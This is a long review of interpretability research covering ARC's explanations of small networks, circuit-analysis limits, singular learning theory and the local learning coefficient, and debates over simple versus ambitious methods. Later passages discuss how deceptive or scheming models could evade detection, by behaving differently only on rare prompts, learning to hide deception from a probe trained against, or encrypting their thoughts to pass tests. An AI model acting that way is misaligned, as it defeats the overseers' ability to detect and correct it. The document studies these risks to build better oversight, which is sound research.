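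ARC's stricter test measures how much luck the explanation leaves unaccounted for. It counts one bit for each check the explanation relies on that could have come out either way. Checking the signs and sizes of the weights added 14 bits, comparing the coefficients in the first four regions added 4, and finding two pairs of coefficients equal to one part in $2^{11}$ added 22, for a total of 40. ARC calls a network fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights, and thinks 40 is plausibly low enough. In deeper networks, the number of regions grows exponentially, so an explanation that relied on checking each one would fail this test.

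The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, handles lists of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what five of the neurons do. One tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. Most of the other 11 are densely connected. ARC used the same idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time but uses 22 neurons. ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to this one, so building it did not reveal how the trained network solves the task.

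Readers have since explained more of the network. One approximated four of its neurons with a simple formula based on the two largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared. Another, Keane, sorted the neurons into types such as comparators and "wave" neurons, and found that ablating almost any of them greatly reduced accuracy. Keane then showed that, given which neurons are active at each step, the steps combine into a single linear calculation. Neither account yet predicts the network's accuracy from its weights, as ARC asked.

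### What stands in the way

Errors in SAEs and transcoders matter more for circuits than for single-layer uses such as probing, because they can compound across a circuit's many layers. If each of ten layers preserved 95% of the relevant information, only about 60% would remain at the end. Researchers can add back the part of each activation that was lost, as Arora and colleagues allowed when they tested SAE circuits. This improves the score, but part of the circuit is then a list of numbers that nobody has interpreted. Circuits built from neurons don't have these reconstruction errors.

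Self-repair affects neurons and heads as well. Suppose the name mover heads add 3 to the logit difference, and the backup heads add 2 only if the name movers are missing. Ablating the name movers lowers the logit difference by only 1, and ablating the backup heads alone has no effect. A researcher who tests one group at a time would underestimate the name movers and miss the backup heads. Testing combinations solves this for small cases, but even GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three.

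A behaviour may also lack a single correct circuit. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compared 30 small recurrent networks that all performed a task perfectly. The smallest set of components that met the researchers' criterion contained two components in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Circuit size also depended on the threshold the researchers chose. In one language model, the circuit went from two components to three and back during the second half of training, while accuracy barely changed. A claim that one network has a simpler circuit than another should therefore hold at several thresholds and in networks trained from different random seeds.

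Long reasoning is harder to explain because an attribution graph covers only one token. If a model writes 2,000 tokens before answering, explaining them all would take 2,000 graphs, which someone would then have to combine. Models also usually choose each token partly at random, so a slightly different choice early on can lead to a different argument. If the reasoning has 20 branching points and the model takes the same branch 90% of the time at each, it will repeat the whole path only about 12% of the time. An explanation of one run may therefore be of little use for understanding the next. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, which describes a way to automate the reading of attribution graphs, limits its claims to short factual prompts on one small model and says that long chains of thought will probably require changes.

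### Whether complete understanding is attainable

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao argues that the field can make steady progress because it has demanding metrics that nobody is close to saturating. These are causal scrubbing and his test of replacing the real activations with an explanation's predictions.

As evidence of progress, Gao compares weight-sparse models with the indirect object circuit. That circuit has 26 heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, whereas a weight-sparse model can perform a task of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao concedes that explaining a network trained to be simple is different from explaining an existing one. This is a large concession, because most of the improvement may come from changing the network. The tasks also differ, and judging them to be similarly complex is partly subjective.

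Gao's argument about the metrics is stronger. A test that every method fails completely cannot guide research, but causal scrubbing can be split into parts, and researchers can measure how far performance falls on each. On some tasks, the weight-sparse circuits still worked when Gao and colleagues restricted every node to two values, which suggests that small differences in a node's original value did not matter. However, the metrics do not measure how much of the network anyone has explained. Researchers choose the tasks, and Gao admits that neurons picked at random from the whole model are generally not nearly as interpretable as those in the circuits. Researchers could therefore improve their scores on hand-picked circuits for years while most of the network remained unexplained.

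A commenter on Gao's post doubts that the goal is attainable. If full understanding means being able to answer any question about a model, the commenter argues, the model contains too much detail for a person to hold in mind. Even with unlimited time for each question, a person would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that would make the answer wrong. That leaves good but imperfect arguments. The commenter thinks self-repair and attention heads that work against the right answer make even these difficult, and asks why anyone would still call this lesser goal ambitious. The commenter still likes most of the research and wants it to continue.

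The first objection is convincing for large models. Gao and colleagues spent about a day interpreting each of three circuits, one of which had nine edges. At nine edges a day, a person would need about 3,000 years to interpret ten million weights, and the largest models have far more. Gao and colleagues hope to automate the work, but people would then have to trust explanations they had not checked.

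The second objection is strongest for rare behaviour. If a circuit passes causal scrubbing on 10,000 prompts, hidden structure outside it can't matter much on prompts like those. But if a model behaves differently on one prompt in a million, a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 1% chance of including one. Scheming, which Gao hopes to detect by looking inside models, might appear just as rarely, and testing a circuit only on ordinary prompts would not rule it out.

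ARC's approach avoids the first objection because nobody has to read the explanation. ARC wants an algorithm that calculates a model's properties from its weights, including the probability of rare events, and says that "interpretability" may be the wrong word for this. Such an algorithm could in principle meet the second objection too, since it wouldn't need the rare prompt to appear in a sample. So far, ARC has roughly matched the efficiency of sampling only on networks with at most 32 parameters.

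## Singular learning theory as an interpretability method

Researchers who use singular learning theory (SLT) study how far a network's weights can change before its behaviour changes, while those who look for circuits study which parts of the network produce a behaviour. SLT researchers hope that measuring this will show how complex a solution the network has learned and, if they repeat the measurement during training, when it learned something new.

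### Why neural networks are singular

Many settings of a neural network's weights compute exactly the same function. If a neuron outputs zero on every input, its outgoing weights can take any value without affecting the network's predictions. The weights of neurons that do affect the predictions can also change together without changing the function. In the common ReLU design, a neuron passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Doubling such a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged.

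A statistical model is *regular* if it meets two conditions. Different parameter settings must always give different predictions, and the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the predictions are to small parameter changes, must show some sensitivity in every direction. A model that fails either condition is *singular*, and neural networks usually fail both.

Classical formulas for model complexity assume a regular model, whose loss is shaped like a bowl near the best parameter setting. The loss of a singular model instead has flat valleys, sometimes several that cross. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe worked out the formulas that apply to singular models.

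His central quantity measures how quickly the set of good solutions shrinks as the definition of "good" becomes stricter. Let $K(w)$ be the amount by which the loss at parameter setting $w$ exceeds the minimum, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby settings where $K(w)$ is less than $\epsilon$. For a single parameter with $K(w) = w^2$, these settings form an interval of length $2\epsilon^{1/2}$. For $K(w) = w^4$, the length is $2\epsilon^{1/4}$. Making $\epsilon$ 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first interval by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of only 10.

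Watanabe proved that, under some technical conditions, the volume always follows a law of this form when $\epsilon$ is small:

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log \epsilon)^{m-1}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, $m$ is a whole number called the multiplicity, and $c$ is a constant. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) applied the definition to the neighbourhood of one trained solution, which gives the local learning coefficient (LLC). The LLC is 1/2 for $w^2$ and 1/4 for $w^4$. When $m = 1$, $\lambda$ is the number of extra bits needed to specify a good solution each time the permitted error halves. A solution with a lower LLC therefore needs less precise weights.

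In a regular model with $d$ parameters, each parameter contributes 1/2, so $\lambda = d/2$. In a singular model, $\lambda$ can be much smaller. Suppose a model has ten parameters that affect the loss separately. If the loss rises as $w^2$ along six of them, rises as $w^4$ along two and doesn't change along the last two, then $\lambda = 6/2 + 2/4 + 0 = 3.5$, compared with 5 for a regular model. Parameters that interact can lower $\lambda$ further. For the loss $w_1^2 w_2^4$, $\lambda$ at zero is only 1/4.

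### Accuracy against complexity

Watanabe's main results concern Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner does not settle on one parameter setting. It gives every setting a probability, which rises if the setting fits the data well. After $n$ training examples, the probability of a region $W$ of parameter space is proportional to

$$Z_n(W) = \int_W e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw$$

where $L_n(w)$ is the average loss on the examples and $\varphi(w)$ is the prior, the probability density before any data arrive. The *free energy* is $F_n = -\log Z_n$, so the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. For large $n$,

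$$F_n = nL_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n + \text{a bounded remainder}$$

Here $w^*$ is the best solution in the region, and $\lambda$ and $m$ are its learning coefficient and multiplicity. The first term penalises errors and the second penalises complexity. When $\lambda = d/2$, the first two terms are the Bayesian information criterion, a standard formula for choosing between regular models.

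Suppose a network could learn either of two solutions. Solution A has a loss of 0.010 and $\lambda = 50$. Solution B is slightly more accurate, with a loss of 0.009, but has $\lambda = 200$. Ignoring the smaller terms, A has the lower free energy as long as

$$0.001\,n < 150 \log n$$

With 100,000 examples, the left side is 100 and the right side is about 1,727, so the learner strongly favours A. The two sides are equal at about 2.2 million examples, and beyond that the learner favours B.

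The switch is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on free energy. At 2.1 million examples, A's free energy is lower by about 84, so A is about $e^{84}$ times as probable as B. At 2.3 million, B's is lower by about 103. SLT researchers call such a switch a *phase transition*, by analogy with water freezing.

The learning coefficient also determines how well a Bayesian learner does on new data of the same kind. Its expected loss exceeds that of the best available solution by about $\lambda/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. A regular model with a million parameters has $\lambda = 500{,}000$, so its excess loss after ten million examples is about 0.05. A singular model of the same size with $\lambda = 5{,}000$ would have an excess loss of about 0.0005. Counting parameters can therefore greatly exaggerate how much a large network will overfit.

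### Estimating the LLC

Nobody can calculate the LLC of a language model exactly. Lau and colleagues estimate it by sampling weights near the trained ones and measuring how much the loss rises on average:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\right), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\log n}$$

The average is over weights sampled with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w - w^*\|^2\right)$$

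The second term in the exponent keeps the samples close to the trained weights $w^*$, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly. With 100,000 examples, $n\beta$ is about 8,686. If the average loss of the sampled weights is 0.0115 higher than the loss at $w^*$, the estimate is 8,686 × 0.0115, or about 100.

Researchers usually draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which starts from the trained weights $w^*$. Each step moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss on a random batch of data, pulls them back slightly towards $w^*$, and adds random noise. A step takes about as much computation as a training step.

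The estimate depends on several settings:

- **Step size:** Steps that are too small don't explore the neighbourhood and give an estimate that is too low. Steps that are too large make the sampler unstable and can send the loss to infinity.
- **Number of steps:** The loss first has to rise to a stable level, and researchers discard the samples from before that point.
- **Localisation ($\gamma$):** If it is too weak, the sampler may wander to weights with a lower loss than the trained ones, which makes the estimate negative. If it is too strong, the pull towards $w^*$ drowns out the shape of the loss.

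Researchers often check the estimate by varying the step size and looking for a range in which the estimate stays level. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes such a search on a few training runs. With the chosen settings, each estimate used eight separate chains of 4,000 steps and discarded the first 2,500 steps of each. Estimation took about an hour per training run on one TPU, Google's AI processor.

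Lau and colleagues also checked their estimates against known values for deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by a series of matrices. These networks compute simple functions, but their loss has complicated valleys, and a published formula gives their learning coefficient. The researchers generated between 54 and 100 random networks at each of six sizes, from about a thousand parameters to 100 million. The estimates were accurate at every size, although the researchers had to retune the sampler as the networks grew. For the largest networks, they used five times as many steps as for the smallest, and made each step 25 times smaller. Some chains still became unstable. *From Global to Local* (2025) later used these networks to benchmark samplers and found that those that adapt their step size to each weight estimate the LLC more accurately than plain SGLD.

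Ordinary networks have no known LLC values to check estimates against, so Lau and colleagues recommend comparing LLCs only between similar models. They did this with ResNet18, an image classifier trained on a small set of photographs. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower LLCs and better test accuracy, even though most of the networks reached a training loss near zero. The LLC therefore distinguished networks with nearly the same training loss, but so did test accuracy, which takes far less computation to measure. Lau and colleagues did not run a curvature baseline in this experiment.

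Estimating the LLC also took considerable computation. In the experiment on learning rates, each estimate used 3,000 steps on batches of 2,048 images, or about 6.1 million images. The network trained on 512,000 images between estimates, so estimating the LLC involved processing 12 times as many images as training did.

### Sampling from a billion-parameter model

Deep linear networks may be a poor guide to how the SGLD sampler behaves on language models. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested the sampler on the language model Pythia-1B. They first defined a region around the trained weights in which the model's predictions hardly change. Then they ran SGLD with standard settings on the whole model and on five of its components, at four points in training.

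None of the 48 chains the researchers ran at each setting ended inside the region. At the smaller of two step sizes, the noise alone moved each weight by about 0.04 over 160 steps, roughly three times the size of a typical weight. Most of the LLC estimates were negative, which is impossible for a true LLC. To keep the chains inside, the researchers had to make the localisation about 7,000 times stronger than standard. The loss then had almost no influence on where the sampler went, so the samples contained almost no information about the model.

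These results come from short runs on one narrow task, so they don't show that every published estimate for a large model has the same fault. But a stable-looking estimate doesn't rule it out. Researchers should also report how far sampling moved the weights and how much the predictions changed.

Ji and colleagues also found that a component of Pythia-1B may not have a single LLC that anyone could measure. They calculated what an ideal sampler would report if the loss were exactly bowl-shaped:

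$$q = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{s\,\mu_i}{1 + s\,\mu_i}$$

The $\mu_i$ are the curvatures of the loss along different directions, and $s$ is the resolution of the measurement. Each direction adds nearly 1/2 to the result if its curvature is well above $1/s$ and almost nothing if it is well below. For three directions with curvatures of 100, 1 and 0.01, the result is 0.75 at $s = 1$, about 1.25 at $s = 100$, and about 1.49 at $s = 10{,}000$, close to the true value of 1.5.

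The local learning coefficient (LLC) is defined in the limit of perfect resolution. A practical estimate instead counts the directions with enough curvature to detect at a chosen resolution, so two estimates are comparable only if they use the same resolution. In Pythia-1B, the estimate kept rising over the whole range of resolutions tested, because the curvatures were spread out with no gap between constrained directions and free ones.

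### What researchers have found with SLT

Researchers can use the LLC to divide training into stages. Lau and colleagues report that Jesse Hoogland and others used it to detect phase transitions in small transformers as the models developed in-context learning, the ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. The obvious baseline is the loss curve, which developers record anyway, so the LLC is worth computing only when it reveals a change that the curve doesn't.

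Researchers estimate a *refined* LLC for one part of a network by sampling only that part's weights and holding the rest fixed. Ji and colleagues cite work that used refined LLCs to distinguish the roles of attention heads in models whose mechanisms were already known. Ablating each head is another way to study its role and takes less compute.

Later methods measure how a model would respond to a small change in its training data. Researchers choose a quantity $\phi$ to observe, such as the loss on one example, and increase the weight of some type of text in the data by a small amount $h$. The *susceptibility* is the rate at which the average of $\phi$ over the sampled weights changes. They don't have to retrain the model to calculate it, because

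$$\frac{d}{dh}\,\mathbb{E}[\phi]\,\Big|_{h=0} = -n\beta\,\text{Cov}(\phi, \Delta L)$$

where $\Delta L$ is what the extra text adds to the loss for each unit of $h$. The covariance is positive if the two quantities tend to rise and fall together across the samples.

Suppose that in four samples the loss on one photograph of a dog differs from its average by 0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.2. For a second dog the differences are 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.1, so the covariance between the two losses is 0.015. For a car they are 0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and 0.1, so the covariance with the first dog's loss is zero. Giving the first dog more weight in training should therefore lower the loss on the second dog and have no immediate effect on the loss on the car.

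When $\phi$ is the loss on another example, as here, the result is a *Bayesian influence function*. Ordinary influence functions also estimate how one training example affects a model's behaviour on another, but their formula requires inverting the matrix of the loss's curvatures. A singular model has directions with no curvature, so this matrix has no inverse and researchers have to modify it first. The Bayesian version avoids the inversion but requires sampling.

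Hoogland (2025), in the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, said his team believed its influence functions were state of the art at predicting what happens when researchers retrain a model on modified data. This is a good test because researchers can check the predictions against the retrained model. But the claim was the team's own assessment, and he gave no figures. He also showed a map of images arranged by their influence on one another, in which birds, snakes and aquatic mammals formed separate groups. He did not compare it with a map made from the model's activations, which would have required only one run of the model per image.

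Hoogland described another version, in which researchers measured how each type of text affects each component of a small language model, then used a standard statistical method to find the main patterns in the resulting table. The first pattern was roughly uniform. The second separated the attention heads in the *induction circuit*, which continues repeated sequences, from all other heads. It also picked out passages containing such sequences. The method linked a group of heads to the text they handle, but researchers already knew about induction heads and can find them by checking what each head attends to.

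*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) applied susceptibilities to Pythia-14M and found 510 interpretable clusters of text patterns. The clusters remained coherent when the researchers recalculated the susceptibilities in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. About half of the clusters (50.8%) matched SAE latents. This agreement between two unrelated methods is some evidence that the clusters are real, but it doesn't show that susceptibilities reveal more than clustering the model's activations would.

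*Patterning* (2026) reverses the procedure. It starts from a desired change in a small language model and calculates how to reweight the training data to produce it. This reweighting sped up or delayed the formation of the induction circuit. In a second task, judging whether parentheses were balanced, the paper controlled which of two algorithms a model learned by targeting the algorithms' LLCs. These are stronger tests than a map of clusters, because the calculation could have failed to change the model as intended. For the induction circuit, a simple alternative would be to add or remove text with repeated sequences. The method would be most valuable for structures whose relevant training data nobody can guess.

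Ji and colleagues report that researchers have also applied the LLC and related methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a nine-billion-parameter reward model, which scores another model's answers during training. They add that none of the work at this scale had an independently identified mechanism to check against, or separated the LLC from the Fisher information.

### A comparison with simpler measures

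To make that comparison, Ji and colleagues gave Pythia-1B strings of nested brackets in which the model had to close the most recent bracket still open. They used ablation and other standard interventions to identify a circuit of 26 components. They then measured all 144 of the model's attention heads and MLPs at 154 points in training.

At the end of training, components with higher LLC estimates also tended to matter more when the researchers ablated them, with a rank correlation of 0.64 (1 would mean identical rankings). But a simpler measure, the *Fisher trace*, gave almost the same ranking as the LLC estimates, with a rank correlation of 0.997. The Fisher trace is the sum of the curvatures along a component's weights. The two measures agreed this closely under conditions where the researchers kept the LLC samples near the trained weights, where the loss is almost exactly bowl-shaped.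 On brackets in natural text, the correlation between the LLC and the effect of ablation fell to 0.16.

The sampler did better at tracking one change during training. The model gradually learned to represent how far back the last open bracket was, as measured by a linear probe, and the researchers tested which measurements of the components followed this development. The table gives the median correlation across components, first over the whole of training and then after removing the overall trend. The last column compares changes from one checkpoint (saved copy of the model) to the next.

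| Measurement | Whole of training | Trend removed | Checkpoint to checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss increase under SGLD | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Fisher information | 0.38 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Size of gradients | 0.27 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Effect of ablation | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Model's loss on the task | −0.37 | 0.11 | −0.12 |

SGLD clearly outperformed the baselines in the first two columns. After the researchers also controlled for the model's loss and the size of its weights, the correlation was still 0.46. However, the sampler had moved the weights by several times their typical size, so its output measured how badly the model performed after large random changes to its weights rather than estimating the LLC. Ji and colleagues also concluded that this response mostly reflects a trend shared across the model and doesn't show which components are responsible. Someone could find the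 measurement useful without accepting the theory that inspired it, but would then need to compare it with simply adding random noise to the weights.

Curvature also did not reveal redundancy, much as ablating one component at a time does not. The eight attention heads in the model's first layer could partly replace one another, so ablating all eight did far more damage than the sum of the effects of ablating each one alone. Changes in the heads' combined Fisher trace correlated with changes in that sum (0.71) but not with changes in the effect of ablating all eight together (0.03).

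These results come from one model, Pythia-1B, on one artificial task, which it performed correctly only 59.5% of the time. They still suggest that someone who wants to know which components matter should ablate them or measure their curvature before estimating LLCs.

### Skalse's criticism

SLT became popular in AI safety partly because it seemed to explain why neural networks generalise (do well on new data) despite having enough parameters to memorise their training examples. Joar Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) argues that SLT does not explain this.

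A network can fit the same training data with many functions, most of which would do badly on new data. A popular account of SLT explains why training finds one that does well: learning favours solutions with a low learning coefficient, these solutions are simple functions, and simple functions generalise. Skalse rejects the claim that these solutions must be simple. The number of parameter settings that produce a function depends on the model's design, so a complicated function can have a low learning coefficient.

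His example is a model with 15 parameters that learns polynomials:

$$f(x) = \theta_1 + \theta_2\theta_3\,x + \theta_4\theta_5\theta_6\,x^2 + \theta_7\theta_8\theta_9\theta_{10}\,x^3 + \theta_{11}\theta_{12}\theta_{13}\theta_{14}\theta_{15}\,x^4$$

The functions $f(x) = 1$ and $f(x) = x^4$ both fit training data consisting of the single point (1, 1). Most people would consider the constant function simpler. Skalse claims that $x^4$ has the lower learning coefficient, because more changes to the parameters leave it unchanged, and that the model is therefore more likely to learn it.

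This example doesn't work as he describes. If the inputs are varied enough to distinguish the polynomials, the loss behaves like the sum of the squared errors in the five coefficients. Each coefficient has its own parameters, so their contributions to $\lambda$ add up. Each contributes 1/2, whether its correct value is 0 or 1 and however many parameters are multiplied to form it. The total is therefore 5/2 for every polynomial the model can express, including the constant and $x^4$. The smaller multiplicity term even favours the constant slightly. If the only input is $x = 1$, every solution has $\lambda = 1/2$.

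Skalse's general point survives, however, because Lau and colleagues give an example that does work. Their model has one parameter $w$ between 0 and 1 and mixes two functions:

$$f(x, w) = w^8 f_1(x) + (1 - w^8) f_2(x)$$

Let $f_1$ be a simple function and $f_2$ a long table of random values. Near $w = 0$, the model differs from $f_2$ by an amount proportional to $w^8$, so the squared error grows as $w^{16}$ and $\lambda = 1/16$ for $f_2$. Near $w = 1$, the squared error grows with the square of the distance, so $\lambda = 1/2$ for $f_1$. Because $\lambda$ is lower for $f_2$, the model is biased towards the random table. Lau and colleagues accept that the LLC measures how complex a function is for a particular model to implement, but suspect that in real neural networks it may be closer to a general measure of complexity.

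Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne and one of Lau's co-authors, replied to Skalse by separating two questions. The first is how a model with more parameters than it needs can generalise at all. He thinks SLT comes close to answering this, apart from some open questions about its assumptions. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well on real data. He agrees that SLT doesn't answer this, but he thinks it usefully reduces the question to why networks trained on such data have low learning coefficients. Skalse said he could not have described his own criticism better. Murfet also accepted that some popular writing about SLT had misled people on this point.

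Another commenter tried to fill this gap by arguing that if a small network could have generated the data, a larger network can reproduce them without using all its neurons. The unused neurons create extra freedom, which lowers the learning coefficient, so learning would favour functions that small networks can compute. Skalse answered that this assumes the world resembles the output of a small neural network, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

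Skalse prefers an explanation of why neural networks generalise well that does not use SLT. He argues that randomly chosen weights are exponentially more likely to produce a simple function than a complicated one, and that training behaves roughly like choosing at random among the weights that fit the data. A commenter objected that the mathematics behind this argument gives only an upper limit on how likely complicated functions are. The same limit applies to polynomial models, which can still generalise badly, so Skalse's account doesn't explain what makes neural networks better either.

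He also criticises SLT for relying on the limit of infinite data, where older theories already guarantee good generalisation. Murfet replied that it is an empirical question how much data the formulas need. He said they had worked surprisingly well with little data in small models, but he considered it an open question whether they would be as useful for large language models.

By the end of the exchange, the two agreed that SLT is more promising for studying phase transitions than for explaining generalisation. Interpretability researchers also mostly use it to study phase transitions. Skalse's argument still matters to them because a fall in the LLC does not by itself show that a network has switched to an algorithm a person would find simpler.

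### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

The free-energy formula describes Bayesian learners, but developers train networks by gradient descent. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every parameter setting and shifts to another region as soon as that region becomes more probable, whereas gradient descent follows one path from a random starting point. In the example with solutions A and B, a Bayesian learner with five million examples would favor B. A network trained on the same examples could reach A first and stay there if every path from A to B passed through weights with a much higher loss.

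The free-energy formula also describes what happens as the number of examples grows, whereas a developer sees what happens as the number of training steps grows. A change during training may resemble a Bayesian phase transition without having the same cause. The ResNet18 results show one difference, since Lau and colleagues changed the LLC by changing the learning rate and batch size, neither of which appears in the formula.

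Skalse thinks the gap between Bayesian learning and gradient descent is fairly small, because experiments suggest that gradient descent behaves much like Bayesian sampling. Murfet thinks the gap is probably larger. Hoogland acknowledges it and proposes deriving predictions for Bayesian learners, then testing those predictions on networks trained in the usual way.

Researchers can measure the LLC without assuming that the network learned like a Bayesian, because the LLC describes the loss around a particular set of weights, however training found them. They do need that assumption to explain why training reached those weights, or to predict what different data would have produced. *Patterning* makes the assumption explicitly, so its experiments also test it in small models.

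### Hoogland's case for theory in AI safety

Hoogland compares AI to the early steam engine. Engineers improved steam engines by trial and error until they were working at pressures nobody understood well. In 1817 a steamboat boiler exploded at Norwich and killed ten people. A parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests, and called for research into how gases behave. Thermodynamics later explained why engines worked and when they would fail. Hoogland regards today's safety tests and guardrails as the equivalent of pressure tests and valves, and SLT as a possible start on a comparable theory for AI.

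Hoogland's argument that AI needs such a theory begins with training data. Developers make models safer mostly by using ordinary training methods on different data, such as examples of helpful answers or people's judgements of which answer is better. The data shape the structures inside a model, and those structures determine how it behaves after release. He sees a problem at each step. Two models can achieve the same loss by learning different algorithms. They can also behave identically in training but differently afterwards, as an honest model and a deceptive one might, so tests on the training distribution can't tell them apart.

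If the shape of the loss around a solution reflects the algorithm the network has learned, researchers could use SLT to infer a model's structure from measurements such as susceptibilities, then choose data that would produce the structure they want. Hoogland calls this premise a hypothesis. He compares the long-term goal to designing a material with specified properties.

Susceptibilities predict the effect of small changes in the data, but a released model may encounter large ones. Hoogland suggests that calculating further terms in the same mathematical series may be enough to predict the effect of large changes, as it often is in physics. However, this approach can fail when there is a phase transition. In the example with solutions A and B, suppose there are 2.1 million training examples, so A's free energy is lower by about 84. If a slight change in the data raises A's loss by 0.00005,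 A's free energy rises by 105, which is enough to move nearly all the probability to B. A researcher who had sampled only weights near A would have had no information about B and could not have predicted the switch.

Hoogland proposes studying the transitions a network goes through during training, as biologists study the points at which an embryo's cells become specialised. There should be far fewer transitions than final structures, which would make a network easier to understand through its development. A warning system based on this approach would have to detect each transition close to when it happened. In Pythia-1B, the SGLD measurement tracked the model's development over the whole of training, but its correlation with changes between consecutive checkpoints was only 0.05.

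## Dividing research effort between simple and ambitious methods

A researcher with a problem to solve this month should use whatever solves it. A funder, a team leader or someone choosing a first project also helps decide which methods will exist in five or ten years, so a method that loses to a linear probe today may still deserve their support. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, points out that researchers once mocked neural networks themselves as a dead end, and that reinforcement learning went from deeply unfashionable to central in 2022. These cases show that an unpopular research area can recover, but Potts doesn't count the areas that never did.

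If his livelihood depended on judging how risky a model was, Potts would rely on large teams of people and AI systems looking for weaknesses in its behaviour. He would also make a "serious long-term investment" in interpretability, because he expects behavioural tests to fail eventually as the stakes rise. He admits that he has no success story in safety. When an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users extravagantly in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behaviour. OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt, and as far as the public knows, nobody analysed the model's circuits or activations to find or fix the problem.

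Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, by Eric Ho, uses the same incident to argue for much more investment. OpenAI's expert testers had felt that something was off before the release, and Ho thinks good debugging tools might have helped them find the cause. Those tools did not yet exist, whereas Potts is describing methods that worked in 2025. Goodfire sells such tools, so it would profit from them.

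### DeepMind's case for moving the next researcher

Google DeepMind's argument is about the marginal researcher, the next person to join the field or change direction. Someone can accept it and still want many people to continue reverse-engineering.

The team mainly wants the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work, to go well. The argument doesn't depend heavily on this aim, because the team says they would pursue many other practical goals in roughly the same way.

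The team also wants its work to pay off within about ten years. It thinks AGI could plausibly arrive in two to five years, and it particularly values work that would be ready by then. It considers these short timelines the most important to influence, and they are also the ones in which today's models are the best guide to future dangerous models. Even if AGI were 20 years away, the team would still want frequent feedback, because it believes long-term progress generally breaks down into shorter steps.

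The team also claims that research with feedback makes faster progress for the same effort. Its main evidence is its own work on SAEs in 2024. That work had a score to improve, but the score was not very informative. The experience is therefore better evidence for choosing informative measures than for avoiding open-ended research.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that this kind of feedback favors projects that beat black-box methods, whether or not they produce any understanding. DeepMind's team would answer that a proxy task can also test understanding, by testing a prediction. That works only if funders reward a successful prediction as much as a higher score.

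The last premise is that too many researchers already do curiosity-driven work because it appeals to them most. The team offers this as an impression, without a count, and finds it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering in particular is overcrowded. This is a gap in the argument, since a field could have too much undirected exploration and still have too few people working on a hard, well-defined problem such as explaining a small network completely. Team members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work the field needs, but they agree that some researchers should do it.

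The team advises newcomers to choose subjects that few people have explored, and says that in late 2025 it was much easier to have a large impact on the interpretability of reasoning models than on SAEs. It holds projects on toy models and very small language models to a higher standard, because the quirks of these models may not appear in larger ones. It also points out that simple methods need less computing power, which matters most to people outside the big companies.

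### Whether simple methods will keep working

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao compares simple methods to debugging a program by making it print messages. Each message gives the programmer a little information, and together they can create a misleading picture. A proper debugger shows the program's whole state and often reveals several false assumptions at once. Gao also compares using an alignment technique that works for unknown reasons to fixing software by switching settings until the fault goes away, because nobody can say when such a fix will stop working. He adds that many pragmatic approaches will definitely break at some point, and their users are only hoping they will last long enough.

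DeepMind's team expects that, if AGI comes soon, the first truly dangerous systems will be fairly similar to current language models, so methods that work now have a reasonable chance of working on those systems. If future systems are very different, it is hard to know what will carry over, and the team says much existing interpretability work does not carry over. This weakens Gao's argument for studying the details of today's networks, but not his claim that knowing why a fix works helps people predict when it will fail.

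However, that knowledge doesn't always require reverse-engineering. Von Klinski and colleagues built datasets in which each misleading cue conflicted with the truth, and used them to find out which cues several lie detectors relied on. Their method could test only the cues they had thought of, a limit that a full account of the network would not have. The case for ambitious methods therefore depends on how often a safety method will fail because of something nobody thought to test.

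A commenter under Gao's post argues that simple methods lose their value when developers act on their results. Many safety techniques find a signal of bad behaviour and then optimise against it. Optimising a model to lower a deception probe's score rewards it equally whether it stops deceiving people or starts representing deception in a way the probe doesn't detect.

Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of a model, 40 of them deceptive, and the probe flags 90% of the deceptive ones and none of the honest ones. If the developer discards the 36 flagged versions, 64 remain, of which 4 (about 6%) are deceptive. If the developer instead trains the 36 until the probe no longer flags them, and half become honest while half learn to hide their deception, 22 of the 100 are deceptive and the probe flags none of them. The commenter therefore considers it safer to select with a signal than to train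 against it, but expects any such method to reach a limit.

On this view, ambitious interpretability could ultimately achieve more than simple methods. Researchers who understand why a model deceives could correct the cause instead of suppressing the signal, and a fuller explanation may also make deception harder to hide. Another commenter thinks black-box methods are even more vulnerable, because a model could in effect encrypt its thoughts and pass every test until it was too late.

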